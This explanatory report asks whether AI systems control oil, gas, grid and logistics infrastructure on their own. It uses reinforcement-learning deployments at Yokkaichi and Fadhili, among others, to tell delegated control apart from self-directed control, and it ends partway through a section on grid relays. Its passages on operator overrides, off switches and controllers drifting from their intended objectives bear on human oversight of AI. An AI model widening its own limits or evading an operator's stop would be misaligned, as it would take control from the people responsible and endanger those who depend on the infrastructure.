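# Do AI systems already control oil, energy and logistics infrastructure on their own?

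## What would count as self-directed control?

Computers run much of the equipment that moves oil, electricity and goods. They open valves in refineries, regulate the voltage on power lines and route parcels through warehouses, often without a person approving each action. Engineers built such systems long before anyone applied machine learning to them. More recently, companies have added software that learns from data, and some people now claim that AI systems already control this infrastructure on their own.

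Whether AI systems already control this infrastructure on their own depends on what "control" means. Machines have controlled refineries and grids for decades in the sense that a thermostat controls the temperature of a room, so in that sense the claim is correct but unremarkable. An owner controls a business in a much stronger sense, because the owner decides what the business is for and nobody on the staff can overrule that decision. It would be extraordinary news if AI systems controlled pipelines in that way. It is easy to present evidence of the first kind of control as if it showed the second.

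### One tank and one valve

Engineers at a chemical plant might want to keep the liquid in a tank at a level of 3 metres while it flows in at the top and out through a valve at the bottom. This target level is called the set point. A sensor measures the level, and a controller (a small computer) compares the measurement with the set point and sends a command to the valve. The valve moves, the level changes, and the sensor measures again. This cycle is a control loop. If no person is involved between the measurement and the command, it is a closed loop.

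The controller's rule can be very simple. With the level in metres, it might be:

valve opening = 50% + 40% × (level − 3.0)

Suppose a controller tries to hold the water in a tank at 3 metres by adjusting the outlet valve. The valve is half open at 3 metres. It opens to 70% at 3.5 metres, so the tank drains faster, and closes to 30% at 2.5 metres. If the inflow rises permanently and the valve has to stay at 60%, the level settles at 3.25 metres instead of returning to 3. Real controllers usually correct this by adding a second term that keeps growing for as long as any error remains. The rule was not learned from data, and nobody approves the controller's commands, which it may send every second.

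A plant can have hundreds of such loops. The computers that monitor and command them make up the control system. Engineers call it a distributed control system (DCS) within a plant, and supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) across a wide network such as a pipeline or a grid. The operator is the person in the control room who supervises the equipment and can intervene, for instance by typing in a new set point or by switching a loop to manual and moving the valve directly. Operating limits are the bounds within which the control system accepts a controller's commands, such as a valve opening between 10% and 90%. An interlock is an automatic safety function that works independently of the controller. For example, if a separate switch detects liquid at 4.5 metres, the interlock shuts the inlet whatever command the controller is sending.

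Suppose the company replaces the simple rule with a program that learned from a year of the tank's records. If the program shows "open to 70%" on a screen and waits, it is an advisory system, where the program recommends and a person decides and acts. If it has write access, meaning permission to send commands or change data as well as read it, it can run the loop itself. The program may be identical in both cases, so we can learn very little about who is in control from how clever the software is.

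### Automation, AI and autonomy

In this report, automation means equipment that follows fixed rules, AI means software that learned its behaviour from data or can reason about problems in general, and autonomy means acting without a person's approval. People often use these words interchangeably, and definitions elsewhere are looser. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), part of a human-factors standard from the US aviation regulator, defines automation as the "independent accomplishment of a function" that a human used to carry out, which includes some autonomy in the definition.

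The power grid is a good example of autonomy without AI. When generation falls short of demand, the grid's frequency drops, and relays disconnect customers in stages until generation and demand balance again. This scheme can cut off up to half of a network's load, according to *Systematisierung der Autonomiestufen in der Netzbetriebsführung*, a 2020 paper from VDE, the German electrical engineering society. The relays act without an operator's command, but they only compare the frequency with thresholds that people chose in advance.

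*An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment* (Huang, Kapoor and Louise, 2026) describes an AI system without autonomy. Its agents, which run on large language models, carry out the engineering studies that a new power plant or large consumer needs before it can connect to the grid. The system scored higher than every rival system on 519 power-system tasks, but it cannot itself connect anything to the grid. One of its design principles is "Agents prepare the work and people decide", and a named person must sign each decision.

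Automation can also come without the other two. When a power line is about to overload, a grid company's control system can calculate which generators should reduce their output. This is ordinary optimisation without learning, and in the practice VDE surveyed, an operator typically gives final approval. A learned controller with write access has autonomy without automation, as does a field engineer with standing permission to open a breaker.

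### Four questions

These cases come apart once we ask four things about a system:

1. Does it act, or does it only advise?
2. How much can it affect?
3. Who sets its goals and limits, and can it change them?
4. Can people stop it in time?

The first question is mostly about write access, which product names don't reliably indicate. Haufe's *Vom Assistenten zum autonomen Agenten*, a September 2026 article from a German business publisher, compares two pieces of software that are both called agents. One, piloted in the planning office of a local grid company, requests missing documents by itself and writes what it has read into the planning data, so it does act, though only on records. The other works in a grid control room, which sounds far more alarming, but in its pilots it has only read access and gives advice.

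Some systems can affect much more than others. In *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a white paper from Idaho National Laboratory, Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) contrast an AI that writes text messages about outages, which a utility can automate fully, with one that controls a transmission breaker, which in their view belongs under human supervision. They grade the possible damage by several measures, including the size of an outage (from one home to a whole region) and its length (from moments to days). Haufe also considers how often the step runs and whether anyone can reverse it before harm occurs. Frequency matters because small errors add up when a slightly wrong command goes out ten thousand times a day.

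It is harder to tell who sets the goals and limits, because one system can adjust another's set point. Suppose the plant installs an optimiser above the tank's controller, and the optimiser moves the set point between 2.5 and 3.5 metres to save on pumping costs. A machine now sets the controller's goal, but people told the optimiser to minimise cost and chose the range. Judging whether the control is self-directed therefore means tracing each goal and limit upwards to see whether a person ultimately set it.

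Learning complicates this but does not overturn it. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, to choose actions that earn a high score under rules its designers write. The program may find a way of scoring well that no designer imagined, and this can be dangerous, but it is still pursuing the designers' goal. Behaviour can also drift while the official goal stays the same. In one of the failures that Stewart and colleagues list for autonomous grid control, operators give feedback meant to damp brief disturbances, and the feedback gradually moves the controller away from robust settings. Somebody who looked only at the written objective would miss the change, so the question has to cover the system's behaviour as well as its documentation.

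Limits count only if something outside the system enforces them. Haufe argues that the software around a language-model agent must impose limits through narrow write permissions and fixed stopping points, and that a rule in the agent's written instructions is not enough.

In the fourth question, "in time" means that an operator must notice the problem, decide what to do and do it before the harm occurs. Suppose the tank has a floor area of 10 square metres, half a cubic metre flows in each minute, and the controller wrongly shuts the outlet. The level rises 5 centimetres a minute and takes half an hour to get from 3 metres to 4.5. An operator who sees the alarm within five minutes has plenty of time. If the tank had a hundredth of the floor area, the same rise would take 18 seconds, which is too fast for an off switch to be useful, so only the interlock could help. Operators who have stopped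 checking a reliable machine take minutes longer to notice a fault. Stewart and colleagues advise utilities to give every AI system on the grid at least a manual override or off switch. This is only advice, however, and their list of risks includes AI control systems that lack a robust one.

### Delegated and self-directed control

The answers define two kinds of control. In delegated control, a system acts without approval of each step, but people set its goals and limits and can take control back. In self-directed control, a system acts without approval, sets or changes its own goals or limits, and the people responsible cannot readily stop or overrule it. Neither definition depends on how much the system can affect, so a system that runs only a garden pump could in principle be self-directed, while one that can black out a region may be under delegated control.

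An aircraft autopilot illustrates the test. It moves the control surfaces without waiting for approval, and it can affect one aircraft and everyone on board. The crew choose the altitude and course, engineers fixed the range of manoeuvres beforehand, and the autopilot can change neither. The pilots can disconnect it, and Stewart and colleagues, who recommend the same arrangement for the grid, point out that autopilots hand control back to the pilots when conditions become complex or uncertain. This is delegated control, even if the autopilot flies for nine hours out of ten. To be self-directed, it would have to pick another destination or widen its own limits, and keep flying despite the crew's efforts to disconnect it.

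Some systems fit neither definition neatly. A protection relay acts before any human could react, so nobody can stop a particular trip. But people chose its threshold, and they can reclose the breaker or take the relay out of service, so this is delegated control. A system with entirely human goals that nobody could shut off would be worse, because people would have lost control of it, but it still would not be directing itself. A program that rewrote its own goals but could be stopped with a button would not qualify either, because people could still shut it off. The definition of self-directed control requires all three conditions because the strong form of the claim includes all three.

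### How published scales draw the line

Several bodies have published scales of autonomy, but none quite measures self-directed control. In a 2024 paper, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, distinguished three modes of using AI: decision support, co-pilot and active control. These modes describe how directly the software controls the equipment, so they are more precise than a simple division between advising and acting. But a system in active control may still pursue only goals that people set.

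The German scale is more detailed. VDE adapted the levels for self-driving cars to the operation of power grids. The right-hand column below shows what each level would mean for the tank.

| Level | Meaning for a grid | Equivalent on the tank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Operators decide on each command and send it remotely | The operator watches the level and moves the valve |
| 1 | Background software informs operators or proposes actions | A screen proposes 70%; the operator decides |
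| 2 | An operator starts a function, which then runs without further approval | The operator starts a draining sequence |
| 3 | A condition that operators defined beforehand starts the function | Draining starts by itself at 4 metres |
| 4 | Normal operation and common faults run automatically; operators join in for rare disturbances | The plant runs itself on ordinary days |
| 5 | No operator; people set the targets, conditions and rules and start the system | The control room is empty, but people chose the 3 metres |

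In 2020 VDE found only levels 0 to 3 in control-room practice. That finding is dated, and by June 2024 a team was revising the scale, according to a conference talk, *Aktuelle Ergebnisse zur Aktualisierung der Roadmap Netzautomatisierung* (2024). The last row of the table matters more here than which levels are in use, because even at level 5, where no operator remains, people set the targets and the rules. The scale therefore has no level for self-directed control, in which a system would set its own goals.

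Human factors researchers had worried about ladders well before this. An influential list by Sheridan and Verplank had ten levels, and Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people were taking the levels more seriously than expected. Critics object that a single ladder assumes human control must shrink whenever automation grows. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a more flexible scheme, which splits a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, carrying it out) that designers can automate to different degrees. The tank could have fully automatic measurement and analysis, a person choosing the action, and an automatic valve carrying it out. This scheme describes real control rooms better than a single number would, but it covers only how the work on a task is divided and leaves open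 who decided that the task was worth doing.

Legal and technical definitions of "autonomous" differ. bidt, a Bavarian institute for research on digitalisation, compares two. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989 reserves the term for a system capable of "modifying its intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention, control or oversight. The EU's machinery rules call a mobile machine autonomous if its essential safety functions work "without permanent interaction of an operator". A driverless vehicle that shuttles containers around a yard all day could therefore meet the EU definition but not the ISO one. A claim that a port has "autonomous" vehicles is hard to interpret without knowing which definition the writer used.

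US law defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives" (15 USC 9401(3), quoted by Stewart and colleagues). A program that invented its own objectives would fit that definition badly. The wording shows what legislators assumed, but it isn't evidence that no such program exists.

### The looser view

Many people would find this too strict. They would say that a system that makes decisions about critical infrastructure, at scale and without approval, is already autonomous in the sense that matters. *AI-Native Autonomous Infrastructure (ANAI)* (Nogay, 2026) formalizes this view with three conditions for autonomous infrastructure: AI systems must "execute operational decisions without continuous human intervention", improve through feedback, and be part of energy grids, logistics networks or similar systems.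 None of these conditions requires the AI to choose its own goals.

There are good reasons for this view. A hospital loses power whether the command that cut it off served a human's goal or a machine's. The right to take back control may also be of little use in practice. Stewart and colleagues write that running a modern grid increasingly requires choices that exceed what people can process, and warn that staff may lose the skills to do the work by hand or to recognise a risky decision by the AI. If we call a machine autonomous only once it rewrites its own objectives, we may also recognise the danger late.

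The looser standard is too broad because nearly every system meets it. Nogay measures autonomy with an index from 0 to 1, the unweighted average of four scores: the share of decisions that go ahead without a human override (D), how far the system carries out its own decisions (E), its real-time response to feedback (R) and its ability to modify itself (M).

AIx = (D + E + R + M) / 4

Smart grids get 0.65 and manufacturing 0.80, which the paper labels as illustrative values, not measurements. If operators never override the tank's simple rule, it gets full marks for D, E and R and zero for M, for an average of 0.75, which is higher than the smart grid's score. Nogay intends the index for AI and places electricity and early computing near zero, but nothing in the four scores excludes the tank's valve. D also measures how often people overrode the system, not whether they could have, so it is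 the same whether an attentive operator found nothing to correct or had no working switch to override the system.

So two people could agree on every fact about a refinery and still disagree about whether AI controls it. Someone with the looser view would count the closed loops that contain AI, the share of commands sent without approval, and the megawatts, barrels or parcels that depend on them. Large and growing figures would confirm the claim. On the strict view, the same figures measure how much people have delegated to AI, and help show how much harm a mistake could do. Someone with that view would need evidence that a system had widened its own operating limits without authorisation, or had an objective that could not be traced to any person, and also that an operator had tried to take over and failed.

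## How far does AI run oil, gas and chemical plants?

A refinery or gas plant has individual control loops and, above them, programs that coordinate many valves at once. Most of the software in both layers isn't AI. A distillation column that runs for a whole shift without operator intervention may be using a control method from 1922, so we need to know what the older software does before crediting AI.

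### Control without learning

At the bottom are PID controllers, each of which usually reads one measurement and moves one valve. The letters stand for the proportional, integral and derivative terms that the controller adds together. For the tank's outlet valve, the formula is:

valve opening = 50% + Kp × e + Ki × ∫e dt + Kd × de/dt

The error e is the level minus the set point of 3 metres, and engineers choose the three constants Kp, Ki and Kd. The proportional term responds to the present error. With Kp at 40% per metre and the other two constants at zero, this is the tank's original rule, which could leave the level stuck at 3.25 metres. The integral term is the growing correction that fixes this. It eventually supplies the extra 10 percentage points of valve opening by itself, so the level can return to 3 metres. The derivative term responds to how fast the level is changing. If the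 level is rising by 5 centimetres a minute and Kd is 100% per metre per minute, the valve opens by an extra 5 percentage points before much error has built up.

PID controllers still dominate this bottom layer, according to *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025). Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, says these controllers cope poorly with several disturbances at once and with targets that change often.

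Model predictive control (MPC) deals with some of this by looking ahead. It is the main form of what plant engineers call advanced process control, or APC. An MPC program contains a mathematical model of the process and repeats four steps, typically every minute or so:

1. Measure the current state, and use the model to predict the effect of different sequences of moves over, say, the next 30 minutes.
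2. Find the sequence that has the lowest cost and keeps every prediction inside the operating limits.
3. Apply only the first move.
4. Measure again and start over, since the real process will not have followed the prediction exactly.

For the tank, the cost might be:

cost = Σ (predicted level − 3)² + λ × Σ (change in valve opening)²

Both sums run over the next 30 minutes. Engineers also choose the weight λ, and a larger value discourages abrupt moves. The limits might keep the level between 2.5 and 3.5 metres and the valve between 10% and 90% open.

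Suppose the MPC program has data showing that in ten minutes another unit will start sending an extra half cubic metre of liquid a minute, for 20 minutes. The outlet of the 10-square-metre tank can pass at most a quarter of a cubic metre a minute more than usual. A PID controller reacts only once the level rises. Even if it opened the valve to its limit as soon as the extra liquid arrived, the level would climb 2.5 centimetres a minute, from 3 metres to a peak of 3.5. The MPC program opens the valve now, so the level falls to 2.75 metres before the surge arrives and peaks at 3.25.

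An MPC program usually sends set points to the PID controllers, which move the valves. Many plants have another program above it that recalculates the most profitable set points as prices and demand change. Plants have run PID and MPC in closed loop for decades, and neither learns by trial and error. MPC isn't entirely separate from systems that learn, because engineers fit its model to measurements from the plant. But they normally then fix the model, the objective and the limits, and the program only calculates set points from them.

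According to Yokogawa, advanced process control (APC) copes badly with rapid vaporisation and major changes in raw materials, and when rain suddenly cools a plant, experienced operators may have to halt the automatic control and adjust the equipment themselves. Companies have tried to automate these remaining manual tasks with reinforcement learning.

### What reinforcement learning changes

MPC works out its next move afresh at every step, while the plant is running. A reinforcement-learning program does most of its searching beforehand and stores the result as a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every state of the plant. Bloor and colleagues illustrate this with a process whose state consists of a temperature and a concentration. If the program chooses a high flow of coolant, the temperature drops nine times in ten, and one time in ten a disturbance keeps it where it was.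 The designers attach a cost to each step, for example for energy used or for distance from the target. The program then looks for the policy with the lowest expected total:

minimise E[φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_T₋₁]

Here φ is the cost of a step, T is the number of steps, and E is the average over all possible disturbances. A reward is a cost with the sign reversed.

Reinforcement learning doesn't require an exact model of the process, as long as the program can practise on something that behaves like it. But it optimises expected reward, which is an average, so a policy can score very well and still do something terrible on a rare bad day. Bloor and colleagues point out that the usual way of adding limits to reinforcement learning also enforces them only on average, which is typically insufficient for engineering systems. Standard methods also don't guarantee that the controller will be stable or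 return a level exactly to its set point. Much of the research they survey therefore keeps older control methods. In some designs, the learned program only tunes a PID controller. In another, it sets an economic schedule, and an MPC program underneath enforces the limits.

AI can also be used in a plant without moving the valves directly. Yokogawa distinguishes AI that moves valves directly, AI that enters set points for existing controllers, and AI that proposes set points to people. Only the last is advisory. Hiroaki Kanokogi, a Yokogawa manager, said in Hydrocarbon Processing's *AI's use in chemical plant operations* that the vast majority of industrial AI analyses problems, such as signs that a machine will fail, and generally supports human decisions.

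### One column at Yokkaichi

One case of AI moving valves directly is unusually well documented. ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, has a column at its Yokkaichi plant that purifies butadiene, the raw material. The column separates butadiene from a substance with a similar boiling point, so small disturbances matter. It is heated partly by waste heat from other processes in the plant, which varies, and partly by boiler steam, which costs money. Operators had to keep the liquid level in the column steady while using as much of the free heat as they could, so they adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes, day and night. Staff had tried and failed to automate the job with the control system and with advanced process control (APC).

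The company picked this column because it was troublesome to run. "We did not want to replace PID or APC where they already work well," Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa conference, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored article in Control Global. The results therefore compare the AI with people making adjustments by hand, not with a good MPC program.

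Work began in August 2020 with a subsidy from Japan's industry ministry, when the plant still belonged to the chemical company JSR. The engineers built a simulator of the column and trained the program in it. They then tested the trained controller on past operating data, partly to see what it would have done when problems occurred, and on live data. They also checked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. If its behaviour was hard to explain or the energy saving was unclear, they trained it further.

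For the next six months, the AI was an advisory system on the real column. It proposed valve settings, and operators reviewed them and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. The software already chose the settings at this stage, so the later change was to give it write access to the control system.

On 17 January 2022 the engineers gave the AI direct control of the two valves. It ran them for 35 days without a manual takeover, and all the product met its specification. The companies had set 30 days as the mark of success. The run ended on 21 February because the plant was due for maintenance, a Yokogawa executive explained in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*. In Yokogawa's customer story *"A world's first" is now routine*, one of the plant's staff recalled several phone calls during those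 weeks from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system in March 2023, after almost a year of further testing in which the outdoor temperature varied by about 40°C. By 2026 it had been in use for more than four years. Yokogawa's accounts differ on whether the model changed after a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa (2023) lists as a benefit that the same model could stay in use, whereas the customer story describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after the shutdown. Yokogawa made the new version using data and observations from the plant, and neither account suggests that the controller rewrote itself.

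The system's vendor and its customer, the sources of every figure for this case, report a 40% cut in steam compared with manual control. A footnote in the 2023 announcement says the comparison is with the steam the plant used to maintain the liquid level, so the figure doesn't show a 40% cut in all the steam used by the column or the plant. Four years of routine use is better evidence that the controller works, since a plant can turn off a controller that spoils its product, but it doesn't show how much steam is saved.

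### What the algorithm sees, does and scores

The algorithm is called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming, or FKDPP. Yokogawa developed it with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in 2018, starting from a method for training robots with many moving parts.

The companies have publicly outlined the AI's inputs and outputs. A 2021 document from the FDMA, Japan's fire and disaster management agency, lists process data as inputs, such as the feed to the column, the temperature and the amount of material produced. Karthik Gopalakrishnan, a Yokogawa consultant, also named the outdoor temperature as an input in Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025). The outputs are settings for the two valves, which the engineers restricted to a range that is safe for the equipment.

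They have said less about the reward. Gopalakrishnan described it in words: the program earns a reward when the process moves towards the desired result and a growing penalty when it moves away, and it has boundaries that it must not cross. For the column, a reward of this kind might look like this:

reward = −(level error)² − w × steam used

This formula is only an illustration, but it shows where people have to make choices. If the engineers make the weight w too small, the program will waste steam to hold the level steady, and if they make it too large, the program will let the level drift to save steam. When ENEOS adopted the algorithm, Takamitsu Matsubara, the Nara professor who helped develop it, said that the design of the reward function is the key to reinforcement learning. The companies' accounts of the column give no actual formula or weights, so an outsider can't tell how the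 algorithm trades one aim against the other.

The algorithm's long name describes ways of learning from little practice. *Factorial* refers to splitting the choice of action into parts. If each valve has ten possible settings, two valves have 100 combinations and 13 valves have ten trillion, far too many to try. Treating the valves separately leaves 20 settings to score for two valves and 130 for 13. *Kernel* methods evaluate a new situation by its similarity to earlier ones. *Dynamic policy programming* revises the policy gradually, which keeps learning stable when there are few examples. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2020) used the same methods in a related algorithm in *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process*.

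FKDPP needs only about 30 learning trials because it uses these methods and has knowledge of process control built in, according to Kanokogi, one of its inventors. When Yokogawa (2023) put the algorithm on sale, it reported that FKDPP had brought an experimental furnace to its target temperature in about 10 minutes in a test, compared with about 30 for an automatically tuned PID controller.

A policy trained only in a simulator may have learned the simulator's mistakes. AI can also build the simulator itself, and PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025) describes a workflow in which it does so from two years of plant records. Gopalakrishnan says that the method does not depend too heavily on the simulator's accuracy. The six months at Yokkaichi when a person typed in the policy's settings by hand tested this claim, which would be hard to accept on his word alone. Yokogawa trains the controller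 on a separate system away from the plant, then installs a small program on site that exchanges data with the control system.

### Several controllers at Fadhili

In October 2025 Yokogawa and Aramco, the Saudi oil company, announced a larger use of the same algorithm, in the acid gas removal unit at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant. Raw natural gas can contain carbon dioxide and hydrogen sulphide, which is poisonous. In the unit, a liquid containing amines absorbs both gases. Steam then heats the liquid to drive them out, and pumps send it round again. Circulating more liquid and using more steam makes the gas easier to clean but takes more energy, so the operators face the same kind of trade-off as at Yokkaichi, with more equipment involved.

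Yokogawa (2025) describes several coordinated "AI agents" that control the unit directly. These agents are reinforcement-learning controllers, not chatbots, and they work on a common process. Yokogawa trained them in a simulator of the plant, evaluated their reliability, and connected them to the existing control system so that its safety functions still applied. The companies introduced the agents section by section, in three phases, until the agents controlled the unit's core process.

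The companies involved report savings of 10% to 15% of the amine and steam and around 5% of the power, a more stable process and far fewer manual interventions by operators. These are initial results, published while the companies were still evaluating the system in detail. The announcement omits how long the comparison lasted and how the companies allowed for changes in the incoming gas. The figures are believable, and lower than the 40% at Yokkaichi, but they aren't yet strong evidence.

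### Refineries, wells and pipelines

The Kawasaki refinery, also in Japan, has a wider system. Its owner, ENEOS Corporation, belongs to the same group as ENEOS Materials but developed its AI with a different partner, the deep-learning company Preferred Networks. After a two-day trial in 2021, ENEOS began using the first version continuously in January 2023 on a unit that extracts butadiene. The AI reads 363 sensors and adjusts nine valves, according to ENEOS (2023).

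A year later the companies extended the approach to crude oil. Since January 2024 an AI system has run the refinery's atmospheric distillation unit, which carries out the first major step in refining by separating crude into products such as naphtha and diesel. According to ENEOS (2024), the system uses as many as 930 sensors to monitor 24 key factors and adjusts 13 valves at the same time, including when the refinery switches from one crude to another.

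This software commands the equipment, although it seems to have learned in a different way from FKDPP. The FDMA's 2021 document, which predates both installations, describes a program that learned from past records how the state of the plant affects later flows and product properties, and uses this to choose the settings. That is closer to MPC with a learned model than to trial and error. The designers measure success by converting production and energy efficiency into money. The document also calls for limits on the AI's output and a warning when the plant enters conditions outside its training, where a learned model can make wrong predictions with high confidence.

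ENEOS says both systems are more stable and efficient than manual operation, but its announcements give no savings figure. ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes both as being in regular operation. The companies said in 2024 that they planned to install such systems at other ENEOS refineries.

AI also controls some oil wells directly. ADNOC, the Abu Dhabi state oil company, uses RoboWell, a system from the local company AIQ. Control here mostly means managing production, not preventing blowouts during drilling. In many wells, operators inject gas to make the oil lighter so that it rises more easily, and they have to decide how much. RoboWell's cloud-based algorithms operate wells autonomously and adjust them as conditions change, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office. ADNOC first used the system onshore in 2023. In 2024 it was installing it on ten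 wells at its offshore NASR field and planned to add over 300 more that year, Zawya reported. ADNOC later wrote of plans to expand to more than 500 wells and of improvements of up to 30% in the use of injected gas, with 30% being the best result rather than the typical one.

Unlike the system at Yokkaichi, this one connects to the cloud. Gopalakrishnan, who has worked on cybersecurity, said he would not be comfortable opening his control system all the way to a cloud application. If a well depends on a remote program, its owner needs to know what the well will do when the connection fails. A local controller with fixed rules can make the well's behavior predictable in that case.

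Drilling rigs and oil pipelines have automated, closed-loop controls that don't need AI. On a drilling rig, an automatic driller lowers the drill string at whatever speed keeps the force on the bit at its set point. Some steering tools measure and correct the direction of the hole deep underground. On an oil pipeline, controllers at the pumping stations hold the pressure, and automatic trips stop the pumps if it exceeds a fixed limit, while operators in a distant control room start and stop equipment through SCADA. A claim that AI drills a well or runs a pipeline therefore needs evidence of what the learned software adds to these loops, and whether it sends its results to the equipment or to a screen.

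### Nobody on the platform

Aker BP plans to start production in 2027 at Yggdrasil, a development more than 150 kilometres off the Norwegian coast with about 800 million barrels of recoverable oil and gas. Two of its three platforms will normally have nobody on board, and the company hopes to leave the third empty for periods too. Yggdrasil could therefore easily be mistaken for the strongest example of AI running an oil and gas site.

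But operators in Stavanger will run the platforms from a control room on shore, as Gerhard Koch explains in POWER. Koch is a vice president at Siemens Energy, which supplies the electrical and control systems. Moving the operators ashore doesn't determine whether people or AI make the decisions. A person on land can still approve every step on an empty platform, while an AI can move 13 valves at a staffed refinery as the operators watch.

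The AI that Koch describes for Yggdrasil would advise planners and operators by flagging anomalies, ranking jobs and drafting shift plans. Aker BP also wants to be able to start the installation with one button. This is harder because pumps and compressors have to restart in an exact order while the pressure in the wells changes from day to day, and a mistake can cost a week of production. Even so, a one-button start could be a long sequence of fixed steps without any learning, and a person would still press the button. Koch calls fully autonomous operation "a long-term vision", which is more credible because he has a commercial reason to make the project sound advanced.

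### Whole plants

So far AI has run individual columns, units and wells. Running a whole plant is much harder because the units depend on each other, and a change that helps one column may leave the next with too little feed.

Zhu and colleagues trained a program on a commercial simulator of a complete plant that makes vinyl acetate, a raw material for glues and paints. With no prior knowledge of the plant model, the program learned a stable policy that increased production, and it performed about as well as a state-of-the-art model predictive controller (MPC). They called this a first step towards controlling real plants. The result is encouraging for the method, but it is only a modest reason to replace MPC, whose workings engineers can inspect.

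SUPCON, a Chinese control-systems company, makes the most ambitious commercial claims. It promotes "Autonomous Operating Plants" and "Zero-Touch Operations", along with a neural network trained on time series from plant sensors (ManufacturingTomorrow, 2026). Its founder, Chu, is more careful, writing in *A Pathway to Industrial AI for Process Industry* that practical applications of the network have shown a possibility that AI could replace APC and the optimisation software above it. If that happens, learned software will optimise far more of a plant, but somebody will still need to decide what counts as optimal, as with the present software. None of these statements shows a working plant in which AI runs every unit, and the Kawasaki crude unit remains among the widest uses that a company has described in detail.

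In a 2021 survey by Yokogawa, a supplier of control systems, 42% of 534 decision-makers at manufacturers expected AI for process optimisation to have a significant impact on industrial autonomy within three years. Walid Samara of Emerson, another supplier, says in Gulf News' *Emerson executives explain how automation is helping the industry withstand disruption* that only a minority of energy and industrial companies now use AI to change fundamentally how they operate. He blames poor data more than weak algorithms. His colleague Samer Najm adds that many plants in the Gulf have old control systems, and an AI can act only through the instruments and valves that a plant already has.

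Samara recommends that companies start with clean data, let the AI advise, and then give it closed-loop control of a single unit within set limits before copying it to others. Copying is also slow, because each unit has its own raw materials and history, so engineers have to adapt the model each time. Gopalakrishnan says a typical FKDPP project takes one to two years. At that pace, a company whose AI runs one unit very well could still be many years from having AI run the whole refinery.

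### Who is in control at Yokkaichi and Fadhili?

The AI systems at both plants control equipment directly rather than only making suggestions. The Yokkaichi controller sets two valves, and the Fadhili agents control the core of a gas-treatment unit. Operators don't approve each command at either plant.

They control only a small part of each plant. At Yokkaichi, a bad decision by the controller could spoil butadiene or upset the column, but the existing alarms and interlocks remain in place. The agents at Fadhili could do more harm, because gas that leaves such a unit with too much hydrogen sulphide is dangerous, but that plant also keeps its own safety functions. How much protection these safeguards give is a separate question, but they leave the AI able to change less than its list of valves suggests.

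People set the AI's goals. At Yokkaichi, staff chose the column, the target level and the aim of saving steam. The version of the model they run keeps the level within 5% of its target, and they are working on a new one to tighten that to 2%. The AI has found ways of using the valves that surprised experienced operators, but it used them to pursue the company's goal. Yokogawa defines "autonomous control AI" as AI that independently works out the best method of control, and the definition includes nothing about choosing the goal. The companies have published less about Fadhili, and nothing about the agents' reward or exact limits, but the savings they report are the ones a gas company would ask for.

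Operators at Yokkaichi can stop the AI and go back to ordinary control. They probably have time to do so, since they used to adjust the column by hand every 15 minutes. During the first weeks, operators who were uneasy about the AI phoned to ask permission before intervening, which suggests that the obstacle was social. Yokogawa also sells the same algorithm for equipment that needs a new command every hundredth of a second. No one could intervene between two of those commands, so safety would depend on the limits placed on the AI.

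The Yokkaichi column is therefore under delegated control, which the companies' accounts support on all four questions. Fadhili most likely belongs in the same class, although Yokogawa's announcement does not describe how operators stop the agents. It does report that operators now intervene by hand much less often, which implies that they still can.

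## Which power-grid actions are automatic, and which of them use AI?

The most automatic actions on a power grid tend to use the least AI. Power lines don't store electricity, so generators and batteries have to supply as much as customers use at every moment. Otherwise, the grid's frequency drifts from its normal value, which is 60 hertz (cycles per second) in North America and 50 in Europe. Some of the work of keeping this balance is far too fast for people, so engineers automated it decades ago with fixed rules. People kept more of the slower work, which is mainly where machine learning is now used.

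| Action | Typical speed | Who or what acts | What comes from learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off a faulty line | Under 0.1 seconds to a few seconds | A relay and a circuit breaker | Normally nothing |
| Emergency load shedding | Under a second once the frequency crosses a limit | Relays | Normally nothing |
| First response to a change in frequency | Seconds | A governor at each power plant | Normally nothing |
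| Generation control | Every few seconds | A computer in the control centre | Normally nothing |
| Isolating a fault in a local network | Seconds to minutes | Automatic switches, or an operator | Rarely anything |
| Dispatch | About every 5 minutes | An optimiser that operators supervise | Often the forecasts |
| Choosing which plants to start | Hours to days ahead | An optimiser and operators | Forecasts, and sometimes the size of the reserve |
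| Switching major lines to reroute power | Minutes to days | Operators | Proposals, mostly in research |
| Planning new lines and connections | Months to years | Engineers | Some document checks and studies |

### Relays and load shedding

A short circuit can wreck a transformer before anyone in the control room has read the alarm. A protective relay therefore measures the current or voltage at one point and opens a circuit breaker when the measurement meets a fixed condition. On a major line, the relay and breaker usually clear a severe fault within a tenth of a second. On local lines, engineers make some relays wait, so that the one nearest the fault trips first and fewer customers lose power. A widely used rule for the wait, in seconds, is:

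wait = T × 0.14 / ((I / Is)^0.02 − 1)

Here the relay measures the current I and starts timing when I exceeds Is. A larger T makes the relay slower. With T at 0.1, the relay trips the breaker after 1 second if the current is twice Is, and after 0.3 seconds if it is ten times Is. Engineers choose T and Is for each relay, and the relay doesn't adjust them based on past operation.

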